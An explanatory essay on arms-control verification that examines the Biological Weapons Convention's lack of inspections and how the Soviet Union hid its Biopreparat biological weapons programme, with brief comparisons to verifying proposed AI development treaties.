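# Arms-control cases where verification assumptions failed: Biopreparat, Iraq and the A.Q. Khan network

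## What verifying an arms-control treaty involves

An arms-control treaty is an agreement between states to limit certain weapons, give them up or never acquire them. Each member accepts the limits on the understanding that the others will keep to them, so most such treaties include some means of checking. Members can notice cheating only if it leaves traces and somebody outside the government concerned is in a position to find them. That person must also be able to tell a forbidden activity from a permitted one that looks much the same.

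In three cases, outsiders took years to establish what was happening. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty without inspections, and secretly ran a large biological weapons programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Iraq hid nuclear, chemical and biological weapons work from international inspectors, and later could not prove that it had destroyed the weapons. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of suppliers and middlemen.

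Proposed international treaties on artificial intelligence raise the same question, because a government could agree to a limit on AI development and then exceed it in a data centre that no other government knows about.

### From declaration to response

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties comply with an agreement. Treaties do this in quite different ways, but the more elaborate ones follow roughly the same sequence.

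Verification begins with a declaration, a state's own account of its relevant sites, materials and activities, which gives others specific claims to check. Members usually make one when the treaty takes effect and update it afterwards. In the handbook's example, a state declares 35,000 troops under a treaty that requires a cut of 10 per cent a year, so its later declarations should show matching reductions.

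Monitoring supplies the information used to check compliance. Some of it comes from national technical means, a state's own remote monitoring, such as satellites and signals interception. According to UNIDIR, the phrase is also a euphemism for whatever a state's intelligence services know by any method, and negotiators have tended to avoid defining it. Satellites have the great advantage of needing no permission from the state they observe, but they reveal little about underground facilities or small-scale work inside a large complex of buildings.

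For those places, the members need on-site inspections, in which foreign or international inspectors visit sites inside a state. The host knows the schedule of a routine inspection in advance and can prepare for it. Short-notice inspections leave less time to hide things. A state asks for a challenge inspection when it suspects that the host has broken the treaty, which makes the request politically awkward, and states have seldom made one. Even the inspections that negotiators sometimes call "anytime, anywhere" take time to carry out, because a team needs approval, transport and entry to the site. A United Nations (2007) panel of government experts pointed out that on-site inspections detect cheating only if the inspectors know where to go, arrive before the host has removed the evidence, and have enough access once inside.

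Hosts also have legitimate reasons for keeping inspectors away from some things. A chemical company has trade secrets, and an army base holds weapons outside the treaty. Many treaties therefore allow managed access, under which the host may cover equipment or switch off certain computers. However, a cheating state can give the same reasons for restricting access as an honest one.

An international body may collect the evidence and report on it, but in the panel's view the member states are ultimately responsible for judging what it means. Whether a state complies may well remain unclear. The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium (2016), a network of European think tanks, warned that verification of the Biological Weapons Convention cannot give a plain yes or no.

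Enforcement is a separate step from verification, in which the treaty's members decide how to respond to a violation. They can ask the state for an explanation, withdraw from the treaty themselves, or take the matter to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Governments may do nothing about a violation that inspectors have documented thoroughly, or they may act on a judgment that the evidence does not support. Verification deters cheating only when a would-be cheat takes both steps seriously, so the UN panel asked for "clear and assured consequences" when a state breaks its obligations.

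UNIDIR considers certainty in verification neither achievable nor necessary, since even a modest chance of exposure may deter a government from cheating. The test in its handbook is whether a verification system has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation early enough for the other members to act. Verification provisions vary widely between treaties. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) rated those of 31 agreements from 0 to 100, giving most weight to the number of checking mechanisms and the depth of access for inspectors. START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest at about 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored about 19.

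The exact figures depend on weights the researchers chose, but the weighting alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The danger of the weapons does not explain it either, since treaties on high-risk weapons scored on average only 14 points above the rest. Wan and colleagues attribute the strength of the US–Soviet treaties to politics, because each side had the same incentive and ability to demand rigorous checks from the other.

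### Correctness and completeness

A state's declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. A correct declaration can still mislead if it is incomplete. Checking for correctness and checking for completeness require quite different work.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a system called safeguards to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. It is legally required to apply safeguards in 190 states, and in 2023 its staff carried out more than 3,100 verification visits. The agency likens the core of the work to auditing a bank. An inspector compares a plant's records with what the state has reported to the agency, then checks that the material is physically there by counting, weighing, measuring radiation and taking samples. Seals and cameras cover the periods between visits.

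These checks test whether a state's declarations are correct, but they don't show whether it has other facilities that it never declared. A state can also hide undeclared work inside a declared plant. The IAEA (2022) safeguards glossary gives the example of an operator who secretly puts extra uranium into an inspected reactor, leaves it there long enough for some of it to turn into plutonium, and takes it out again.

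For about two decades the agency concentrated on declared plants. In 1991 its inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, part of it hidden within its declared nuclear programme. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the older system had repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, although each of the weapons programmes involved was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. The stronger system that followed has had no known major failure. That is encouraging, but there have been only a few known attempts at serious violations, and the record would not include a failure that nobody has discovered.

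The duty to look for undeclared work predates 1995, when the IAEA's board "reaffirmed" that safeguards should verify both correctness and completeness (US Department of Energy, 2021). According to an IAEA (2013) report to the board, inspectors have both the right and the obligation to seek credible assurance that no material has gone missing from declared activities and that the state has no undeclared ones.

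The agency's annual findings still reflect the distinction. If a state has accepted the wider access it introduced in 1997, and the agency has found no problems, the agency can conclude that *all* nuclear material there remained in peaceful activities. For a state with just an ordinary comprehensive agreement, its conclusion covers only *declared* material.

Inspectors look for what a state has left out of its declaration by using satellite images, analysing dust for telltale particles, and following up tips from national intelligence agencies. According to an article in the IAEA's *Bulletin*, the agency cannot effectively check whether a declaration is complete without a high level of cooperation from the government. A state with a secret programme has a strong reason to withhold that cooperation, or to offer it only where it would not expose the programme.

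### What inspectors would check under an AI treaty

Nuclear and biological technologies are dual-use, meaning they have both permitted and forbidden uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs, and a tank that grows microbes for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon. AI is also dual-use, which is one reason people who write about AI treaties look to older arms-control treaties for guidance.

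Most proposals start from compute, the specialised chips and computing time that developers use to train and run AI models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a procedure that closely resembles nuclear accounting. Governments would report how many AI chips they have and where, and inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, because few enough companies make AI chips that inspectors could monitor the chain, whereas a developer can spread the training of one model over many smaller sites.

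Inspectors would also have to account for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights in a secure, closely monitored data centre. An audit like a bank's would not reveal a theft, because copying the file leaves the original in place.

### Four assumptions

Anyone who designs a verification system has to take some things for granted. Four assumptions matter most in the Soviet, Iraqi and Khan cases.

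The most basic assumption is that cheating leaves detectable signs. This holds very well for some weapons. A nuclear explosion sends out sound and shock waves and releases particles that distant sensors can pick up, and a network of about 300 stations now monitors for them. Baker notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and give off radiation. The signs are much fainter for dual-use equipment. The United Nations panel conceded that outsiders may be unable to detect some violations of this kind, or to confirm that what they detect is illicit.

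Inspectors also assume that a state's declaration is a sound starting point. They do not have to believe it, but it largely determines where they go and what they measure. If the state keeps its forbidden work away from the declared sites, even diligent inspectors can spend years looking in the wrong places. UNIDIR warns that a cheating state may also use the process to obtain a "clean bill of health".

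The handbook lists the chance to demonstrate compliance among the benefits of verification. An honest state can do this when it has something to show, such as a missile that it cuts up in front of witnesses, but showing that something does not exist is much harder. According to the IAEA glossary, absolute assurance is impossible. The glossary uses the term "credible assurances" instead, so other governments have to decide how much credibility they require.

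The last assumption is that states control the technology. Treaties bind governments, so verification mostly covers governments and their facilities. By 2007, however, the UN panel was reporting that some states had serious trouble monitoring individuals and private groups on their own territory, and it noted the discovery of a secret international network dealing in nuclear-weapon designs, materials and technology.

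### How much a clean search should reassure

If inspectors search a country and find nothing, how much that should reassure anyone depends on how likely cheating seemed beforehand and how good the search was. Let p be the prior chance that the state is cheating, and d the chance that the search would detect a real violation. Assume there are no false alarms, so an honest state always passes.

A clean result can then come about in two ways. Either the state is cheating and the search missed it, which has probability p(1−d), or the state is honest, which has probability 1−p. The chance of cheating after a clean search is the share of the total that belongs to the cheats:

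p(1−d) / (p(1−d) + 1−p)

If p = 0.3, 30 out of a hundred such countries cheat. A poor search, with d = 0.1, catches 3 of them and misses 27. That leaves 97 countries with clean results, and the chance that any one of them is cheating is about 28%, hardly lower than the 30% before the search. A good search, with d = 0.9, misses 3 cheats among 73 clean results, so the chance falls to about 4%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured p or d for a real treaty.

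The result also depends on how strongly a government suspected cheating beforehand. A government that was 90% sure of cheating would still put the chance at about 47% after the same good search. Two governments can therefore read the same inspection report, reason correctly, and disagree about how likely cheating is.

Repeating a search helps if each attempt has an independent chance of success. Ten independent searches with d = 0.1 have a combined detection chance of about 65%, so if all ten find nothing, the 30% suspicion falls to about 13%. But ten visits to the same declared plant are not independent, because if the forbidden work is in another building, every visit will miss it.

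The assumption of no false alarms is optimistic for dual-use technology, because an ordinary vaccine plant can look suspicious to an inspector. Estimating d is a bigger problem. Inspectors have to base their estimate on how they expect a cheat to behave, but the cheat often knows their methods and tries to make the true value as low as possible. If inspectors believe that d is 0.9 when it is really 0.1, they will report a 4% risk when the correct figure is 28%.

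## The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and why it had no inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. It had 189 members by May 2025 (Lele, 2025, *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*). Its text requires no declarations or routine inspections and sets up no agency to carry out inspections.

Other treaties of the period provided for more verification. Tuzmukhamedov mentions three arrangements in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling*, a legal history for the United Nations. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on the IAEA, a Latin American treaty against nuclear weapons created its own agency, and the US-Soviet treaties on long-range nuclear weapons used national technical means.

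### From Nixon's renunciation to a treaty

In 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union both had offensive biological weapons programmes, and President Richard Nixon's administration reviewed the American one. The *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, dated October 1969, described biological weapons as cheap and highly potent, but unreliable and hard to confine to a target. They also act slowly, which makes them poor weapons for retaliation. The staff concluded that the lethal ones had "no clearly defined military utility". Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed keeping a full capability.

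Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had reached a similar view. Cross and Klotz, in *Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention*, recount his visit to Fort Detrick, where the army produced anthrax. He asked what the anthrax was for, and the guide answered that it was much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson saw this as a reason to stop, because a country that already had nuclear weapons gained nothing by showing others a cheap way to kill on the same scale. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, passed Meselson's reports to the president.

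On 25 November 1969, Nixon renounced all use of biological weapons, confined American work to defence and asked for a plan to dispose of the stocks (Nixon, 1969, *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*). He also backed a treaty that Britain had proposed that summer.

The Soviet Union demanded a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons until 30 March 1971, when it submitted a draft covering only biological weapons. *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, sent to Kissinger the same day, said that Moscow apparently expected the United States to ratify the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 ban on using either kind of weapon in war. The Americans agreed to negotiate from the Soviet text, and on 5 August the two sides submitted identical drafts.

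Britain was less happy with the result. CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations* includes a headline from the next day's *Financial Times* reporting that the UK had refused to sponsor the draft. By November a British minister called it "the best available compromise in the circumstances", according to Hansard (1971), the record of debates in Parliament. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty in December by 110 votes to none, and it opened for signature on 10 April 1972.

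The convention could take effect only after 22 governments had ratified it, including those of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. It took effect on 26 March 1975. Tuzmukhamedov and Lele both give that date, but Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, gives 27 March.

### What the negotiators took out

CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019) reprint the British draft in full, so readers can compare it with the American and Soviet text, the *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971).

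| Subject | British draft, July 1969 | US-Soviet draft, August 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Use in war | Explicit ban | No separate ban; the preamble reaffirms the Geneva Protocol |
| Research | Ban on research aimed at producing weapons | No mention |
| Development | No mention | Ban |
| Complaint by a state that says it was attacked | UN Secretary-General investigates and reports to the Security Council | Goes to the Security Council |
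| Complaint about secret production | Goes to the Security Council, which may ask the Secretary-General to investigate | Goes to the Security Council |
| Routine inspections | None | None |

Leitenberg told the US Congress in 2014 that the superpowers had deleted two key provisions of the British draft, on-site verification and a ban on research. The final treaty does omit the research ban. It forbids members to "develop" biological weapons but draws no line between development and the research that precedes it.

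The claim about on-site verification is harder to support. The British draft of 1969 provided for investigations only after a complaint. When a member of Parliament asked whether inspectors could act sooner, Fred Mulley, the minister who had introduced the draft, replied that it was "extremely difficult to see" how they could (Hansard, 1969). Kissinger told Nixon in 1971 that neither the British nor the Soviet draft provided for on-site verification (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*). Leitenberg may have had the Secretary-General's investigations in mind, since members would have had to cooperate fully with them, which could have meant admitting visitors.

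Losing those investigations mattered because, under the British plan, the Security Council would have authorised them in advance and no government could have blocked one. But they would have covered only the use of biological weapons. The Soviet Union later violated the convention by secretly developing and producing such weapons, and a complaint about that would have gone to the Council under either draft.

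### A ban that depends on purpose

In Article I of the treaty, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep microbes or toxins (poisons that living organisms make) of kinds and in amounts that no peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people against it, would justify. The promise also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use them for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. The treaty doesn't list forbidden microbes or set limits on quantities.

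An outright ban on the microbes would have stopped a good deal of medicine. A company that makes anthrax vaccine has to grow anthrax bacteria, and it can legally do so in a fermenter, a tank that keeps microbes warm and fed. If the staff later use the same fermenter, unaltered, to grow bacteria for bombs, their government is breaking the treaty. To tell the difference, an inspector would need to know how much the plant produces, where the product goes and what it is intended for.

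Tonnes of live anthrax would be clear evidence of a weapons programme, because no vaccine maker needs that much. Quantity is much less useful as evidence in a laboratory, where weapons and vaccine scientists may both work with a few test tubes.

Defensive research causes the most trouble. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which put Nixon's renunciation into effect, limited the American programme to defence but still allowed research into the offensive aspects of germ weapons where defenders needed it. This exception is reasonable, since nobody can design protection against a weapon without knowing what it does. But a scientist breeding a drug-resistant microbe to test a treatment might keep much the same notebooks as one breeding it to defeat the treatment.

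About three decades later, an opening statement at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on the Convention said that the treaty "prohibits wrongful purposes", unlike agreements that limit inherently destructive things such as missiles and bombs.

### Consultation and complaint

A member that suspects another of cheating has two options under the treaty. Article V commits members to consult one another and cooperate to solve any problems, if necessary through "appropriate international procedures" within the United Nations. The treaty does not specify those procedures. According to The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018), members worked out a consultative mechanism later, at their periodic review conferences.

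Article VI allows a member of the convention to lodge a complaint with the Security Council, along with all the evidence it can supply. The Council may then investigate, and every member has promised to cooperate if it does. A draft Security Council resolution would have declared the Council ready to consider such complaints immediately and take all necessary measures to investigate them.

Suppose Britain had suspected a Soviet laboratory in the late 1970s. It could have asked Moscow for an explanation under Article V, and Moscow could have replied that the laboratory made vaccines. Britain could then have gone to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union, as a permanent member, could veto an investigation. Britain would also have had to show its evidence to the other governments on the Council, which might have revealed an agent or an intercepted message. Cross and Klotz think this may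 be why the United States and Britain eventually raised the Soviet violation through private diplomacy rather than through the treaty's procedures.

The Secretary-General later acquired a means of investigating alleged *use* of biological weapons. The Trench notes that the Security Council and the General Assembly endorsed it in 1988. Members tried to add wider checks to the treaty itself, but that effort collapsed in 2001.

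### Why governments accepted so weak a system

Cross and Klotz write that American officials thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept any on-site verification. James Leonard, the chief American negotiator, called the treaty a "gentleman's agreement".

Soviet secrecy was only part of the reason. In a 1971 memorandum to Nixon, Kissinger warned that inspections could not work without being extraordinarily intrusive, "to us as well as to the USSR". All the agencies involved therefore considered complaint procedures the only attainable system, "and hence adequate for these particular weapons". But even when no stronger system is attainable, a weak one is adequate only if there is little to lose when somebody cheats. The officials believed this was true of biological weapons, whose "questionable utility" Kissinger cited in the same sentence.

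The United States had also disarmed already. A treaty would commit other countries to a policy the United States was following anyway, and the Americans would give up no weapon they still wanted. Iklé made this argument to the Senate in 1974, in *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, before the United States had ratified the treaty. By then the United States had destroyed its entire stockpile.

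Iklé told the senators that verification was difficult in closed societies, particularly for the ban on development, but gave three reasons to ratify the treaty anyway. The weapons were of dubious military use, so verification mattered less; they were morally repugnant; and a widely accepted ban might discourage a secret arms race in biology. He added that the treaty's limited verifiability should not set a precedent for other agreements, where these special conditions would not apply.

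### A knowing bargain, and what it took for granted

In Iklé's testimony, the American government publicly acknowledged that it might well miss cheats, so it is hard to argue that it overestimated its ability to catch them. No treaty with inspections was on offer in 1971, and the practical alternative was probably no treaty at all, with the United States disarmed and everyone else free to build biological weapons. Cross and Klotz argue that the treaty's framers saw value in a clear rule against these weapons even without the means to enforce it. UNIDIR's test for verification is whether it can detect a militarily significant violation in time. If biological weapons have no military significance, a treaty banning them can pass that test without inspectors.

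All of this depended on the Soviet leaders sharing the American view of the weapons, and there is a strong case that this assumption was wrong. In October 1969 the National Security Council staff wrote that no nation was known to regard biological warfare as important to its security. In the same paragraph they described intelligence on the subject as "necessarily very limited". When the chance of detecting a programme is close to zero, finding no sign of one is almost no evidence that it doesn't exist. The officials were relying on their prior estimate of Soviet intentions, which they seem to have based largely on their own conclusions about the weapons' usefulness.

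The Soviet government reached a different conclusion. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) dates the decision to build a large new programme to between 1969 and 1971, while the treaty was under discussion. Soviet scientists hoped that genetic engineering would give them microbes better suited to war than anything found in nature, whereas American officials had based their judgment on the weapons of the 1960s. Iklé foresaw that advances in biology might be used for weapons, but he cited this as a reason for the ban and did not ask whether it weakened the argument that verification mattered less.

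The Americans therefore knew they could verify little, but they underestimated how much that mattered. The mistake probably did not lead them to give up any weapons, since Nixon had already renounced biological weapons before serious negotiations began.

### The false American programme

The United States may also have given Moscow a reason to cheat. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons research. According to Leitenberg, after Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, the FBI and the Army used a double agent to send messages claiming that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. The CIA and the National Security Council learned of this only in early 1971. The messages stopped by the middle of that year, before any country had signed the treaty.

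Garthoff (2000) asked in *Polyakov's Run* whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". The timing is at least consistent with this, because the false messages arrived in the same years that the Soviet leadership decided to expand its biological weapons program.

Leitenberg called the operation "incomprehensibly foolish" but concluded that it did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty on a massive scale. He based this conclusion on interviews with former officials of the Politburo staff and the foreign ministry, and with senior scientists from the weapons programme. They had a motive to blame the Americans, which makes his conclusion somewhat more credible. The documentary evidence is weaker. The Central Committee papers that researchers obtained contain no reference to the American messages, but they date from 1986 to 1992, at least fifteen years after the messages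 stopped.

In their 2012 history of the programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas had been more open to the possibility that the deception influenced Soviet work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the book, they called the deception "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a stronger passage, in which they suggest that the deception may have led to a "massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax.

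These views are compatible if the deception affected how much anthrax the Soviet Union made but not whether it would keep the treaty. Little more can be concluded because the Soviet records from 1971 are still closed. Soviet intelligence never found the supposed American programme, but officials who were sure it existed could attribute this to good concealment, and the treaty gave them no right to inspect American laboratories.

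## How the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme, 1971–1989

The Soviet biological weapons programme dated from 1928 and had produced working weapons. But Igor Domaradskij, a microbiologist who later joined Biopreparat, recalled that by the late 1960s it had achieved so little that the military command considered ending it. Some officers saw no need for germ weapons when the country's nuclear forces were growing, a view close to that of American officials. Within a few years the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons and begun building the largest programme in the world.

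### Why the leadership expanded a programme it had agreed to ban

The poor state of Soviet biology was a major reason for the expansion. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Stalin and then Khrushchev to suppress genetics. Lysenko lost that influence after 1964, but in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist and one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, wanted to catch up with the West. According to Zilinskas's reconstruction, Ovchinnikov decided that the quickest way to get money was to stress the military uses of genetic engineering. In a remark that may be apocryphal, he said that the party would never pay for ten new medicines, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support."

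Ovchinnikov reportedly put the case to the party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, in a memorandum that took the Soviet nuclear project as its model. This account comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat institute director who defected in 1989. He had not read the memorandum, but friends in the Academy of Sciences had described it to him. In 2013 slides for CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, Leitenberg attributes the memorandum to four scientists and calls their motive "parochial", because they were competing for research funds.

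They found an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor who ran the Defence Ministry's biological weapons directorate. Smirnov had to defend his programme against colleagues who thought it useless, and genetic engineering gave him a new argument. Leonid Brezhnev's Politburo mostly left weapons decisions to the military, so few people outside the ministry were likely to object.

Soviet officials also distrusted the American renunciation. In August 1972 the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to former US weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told weapons scientists that the United States was still making germ weapons, but never showed them evidence. Smirnov probably argued that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies, which a tour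 of an empty army laboratory could not disprove.

It is unclear how many Soviet leaders believed this. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme was over, though they may not have told the people who relied on their reports. Leitenberg's slides suggest a different motive, that the Soviet Union saw the American withdrawal as a chance to gain an advantage. Inspections in both countries might have reassured the leaders if they were acting mainly out of fear, but if they wanted a secret advantage, they would have seen inspections only as an obstacle.

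Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision, including the high probability that the programme would stay secret. This is an inference, since the records are closed. If he is right, the lack of inspections was one of the reasons to cheat.

### Who did the work

The 15th Directorate of the Defence Ministry ran the programme, with Smirnov in charge until 1985. The Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet arms production, oversaw it. Four groups of institutions did most of the work.

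| Organisation | Public role | Part in the weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Defence Ministry institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, with a test site on an island in the Aral Sea | Military hygiene and protection against disease | Research, production and open-air tests |
| Biopreparat | Civilian pharmaceutical enterprise | Research using genetic engineering, production and reserve plants |
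| Agriculture Ministry | Research on animal and plant diseases | Weapons against livestock and crops |
| Health Ministry | Public health, including a network of anti-plague institutes | Mainly defence, with some help to the weapons laboratories |

A secret decree of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which began work in 1974. It officially belonged to the civilian microbiology industry but took its orders from the 15th Directorate. Another decree in 1974 promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, so the secret programme developed alongside a genuine civilian one. *Biological Weapons* (2000), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, also describes a mixture of military and ostensibly civilian institutes.

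Estimates of the programme's size vary with what people count. Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that all four groups together had 40 to 50 facilities, plus the test site. His 2013 slides list five main Biopreparat facilities and 40 smaller ones, which would make about 45 for Biopreparat alone. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover.

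The best-known staff figure comes from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 until 1992, who then emigrated to the United States. In *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999), he said that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities, and that Biopreparat made up over half of the whole programme. That would put the total below 64,000 people and 80 facilities. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) contradicts Alibek, calling the military part the larger one. No public record of the military's staff exists to settle the matter.

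These figures also include everyone on the payroll. Many of the 32,000 made ordinary medical products, cleaned floors or did laboratory work without being told its purpose, so far fewer knowingly worked on weapons.

### Civilian cover and real products

Foreign inspectors first visited Biopreparat in 1991, so any judgment about which methods would have exposed the programme earlier is partly guesswork. But enough is known about how the Soviet Union concealed it to make the guesses useful.

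Every secret activity had a "legend", an innocent explanation prepared in advance. Leitenberg's slides describe three levels of knowledge. The public, including people living near an institute, heard that it did civilian work. Those who learned more heard that it did secret research on defence against biological weapons. Only a small group with special clearance knew that the purpose was to make weapons.

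The middle level was particularly useful because the treaty allowed defensive research and the Soviet Union had a real defensive programme. If a local official asked what an institute was doing, the staff could say that the work was defensive and therefore secret, which explained both the dangerous microbes and the refusal to say more.

Biopreparat also disguised its people and offices. In *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), Alibek recalls that he was an army colonel but never wore his uniform, and that he carried two internal passports, one showing his rank and the other describing him as a civilian employee. The headquarters occupied a vodka merchant's old mansion on a small Moscow street. A car with American diplomatic plates once parked opposite, and its passengers got out, looked at the fence for a few moments and drove away.

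This cover would have worked well against satellites, because from above, a laboratory that studies microbes for weapons looks much like one that studies them for vaccines. Satellites could have picked up the high concrete walls and the troops at the gates of the more important defensive institutes. An analyst might reasonably have found this security odd for a public-health institute, but a government has good reasons to guard dangerous microbes, so the security alone would not have shown what was being protected.

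The institutes also did some of the civilian work they claimed to do. Leitenberg estimates that it made up about 15% of their work, which they kept up for appearances. The Soviet Union already had a large industry that used microbes to make medicines, dietary supplements and protein, so deliveries and new buildings at a similar plant would not have seemed strange.

A routine inspection announced in advance would probably have failed too. The inspectors would have asked to see the declared products, which the managers could have shown them. In nuclear safeguards terms, the declaration would have been correct but incomplete.

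Inspectors who checked for completeness would have had a better chance. If only 15% of an institute's work was civilian, its medicines could hardly account for all its staff, floor space and supplies. An inspector with the right to examine the accounts could have asked what the rest was for. The institute would then have used the defensive legend, and the inspector would have had to decide whether any defensive programme needed so much. A strict material balance, which compares what a plant has made with what it has used, destroyed or kept, would have helped less than it does with uranium, because staff can kill a batch of microbes before a visit and grow another afterwards.

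### Employees who did not know

Most of the scientists, engineers and technicians in the programme did not know its ultimate purpose, according to Zilinskas. Managers divided the work into small tasks under code names and gave each microbe a number. In the defensive programme, institute directors sometimes spent hours rewording a secret order so that uncleared scientists could follow it, then put the results back into code for the ministry. Some otherwise open institutes had one to three closed laboratories that required clearance to enter.

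Vector, Biopreparat's virus institute in Siberia, had 4,200 employees, of whom 30 had the highest clearance. If inspectors had picked 20 employees at random for private interviews, the chance of reaching at least one with that clearance would have been about 13%. With 200 interviews, it would have been roughly 77%, but a cleared employee would still have had to tell a foreigner the truth, probably at great personal risk.

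Random interviews would therefore have been a poor method. Inspectors would have done better to ask for the people who could enter the closed rooms, or for the records. Each institute had two KGB departments, which kept the secret documents and controlled communications. A right to see the institute's records would therefore have achieved little unless it covered the KGB's files.

Dividing up the work this way also protected the programme against spies, since a foreign service that recruited an ordinary technician would have learned very little. It offered much less protection against a senior defector such as Pasechnik, who ran an institute and could describe things that most of his staff could not.

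It is unclear how much the employees knew. Biopreparat's scientists say nobody told them about the 1972 treaty. This is plausible, because *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that the treaty had taken effect but did not print the treaty article containing the ban. Scientists at the military institutes did hear about the treaty, along with the claim that the Americans were breaking it. But Domaradskij remarked that a person would have to be practically an infant not to understand what the work was for. Former weapons scientists have an obvious reason to say they did not know, so their accounts may exaggerate how well the secrecy worked inside the laboratories.

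### Closed sites and partial declarations

The military institutes protected their secrecy mainly by barring foreigners. Soviet rules also placed the programme in a higher category of secrecy than nuclear weapons. The test site was on a remote island in the Aral Sea. Satellites could have photographed the island and the military compounds, and might have revealed unusual activity, but they could not have identified a microbe or shown whether a test was meant to improve a weapon or a gas mask.

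On-site inspection with a right to take samples would have been a much greater threat to these sites than to Biopreparat, because the sites had no civilian products to show. They could still have claimed to work on defence. The strongest evidence against that claim would have been bomb-filling equipment and stocks far larger than vaccine research could need.

After an anthrax leak at the Sverdlovsk institute in 1979, the army shut the production plant there and moved production to a Biopreparat site at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Inspectors allowed to visit only military bases would have missed the production at Stepnogorsk.

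The Soviet government's statements gave other countries little to check. When it announced in June 1975 that it had ratified the convention, its representative said the country had never had an offensive programme and so had no weapons to destroy. The convention required members to destroy any stocks within nine months, but because the Soviet Union claimed to have none, there was no destruction for outsiders to witness.

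Members later agreed to exchange information about their defensive programmes, and in October 1987 Moscow submitted a list that included ten institutes and stations under the Health Ministry. Most of them did work on defence, as declared. But the list also included the Volgograd anti-plague institute, which from 1983 to 1990 worked closely with two Biopreparat institutes on microbes that one of those two was developing as weapons. A visitor to Volgograd would have found a declared defensive institute, and would have had to trace its samples and reports to Biopreparat to discover this other work.

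### Plants that waited for an order

A state can prepare for biological war without keeping many biological weapons. The Soviet Union had at least seven or eight plants with mobilisation capacity, meaning they could start producing weapons when ordered. Leitenberg estimates that together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Planners expected to give that order if a major war with the United States seemed likely. In peacetime, such a plant could make civilian products or stand partly idle.

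Searching for finished weapons would not have exposed this arrangement, because satellites could not photograph, and inspectors could not count, weapons that had not yet been made. It is also unclear whether spare capacity broke the treaty, since Article I does not mention factories that could make germ agents later.

Inspectors who knew the industry might have noticed that a plant was much larger than its market required, or that it had safety systems its official product did not need. But they would have had to visit repeatedly, and might still have failed UNIDIR's test of timely detection. The serious violation at such a plant might begin only a few months before a war, when a government would be least willing to admit inspectors.

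The sources disagree about how much the Soviet Union stockpiled. Alibek writes that the programme held hundreds of tons of anthrax, and smaller stocks of plague and smallpox, near Moscow and elsewhere in Russia. Leitenberg agrees that stocks existed but gives no total. He says that in 1990 they still consisted of older strains that had not been genetically modified. It seems that the reserve plants made a large stock unnecessary, and that the military probably kept some anyway.

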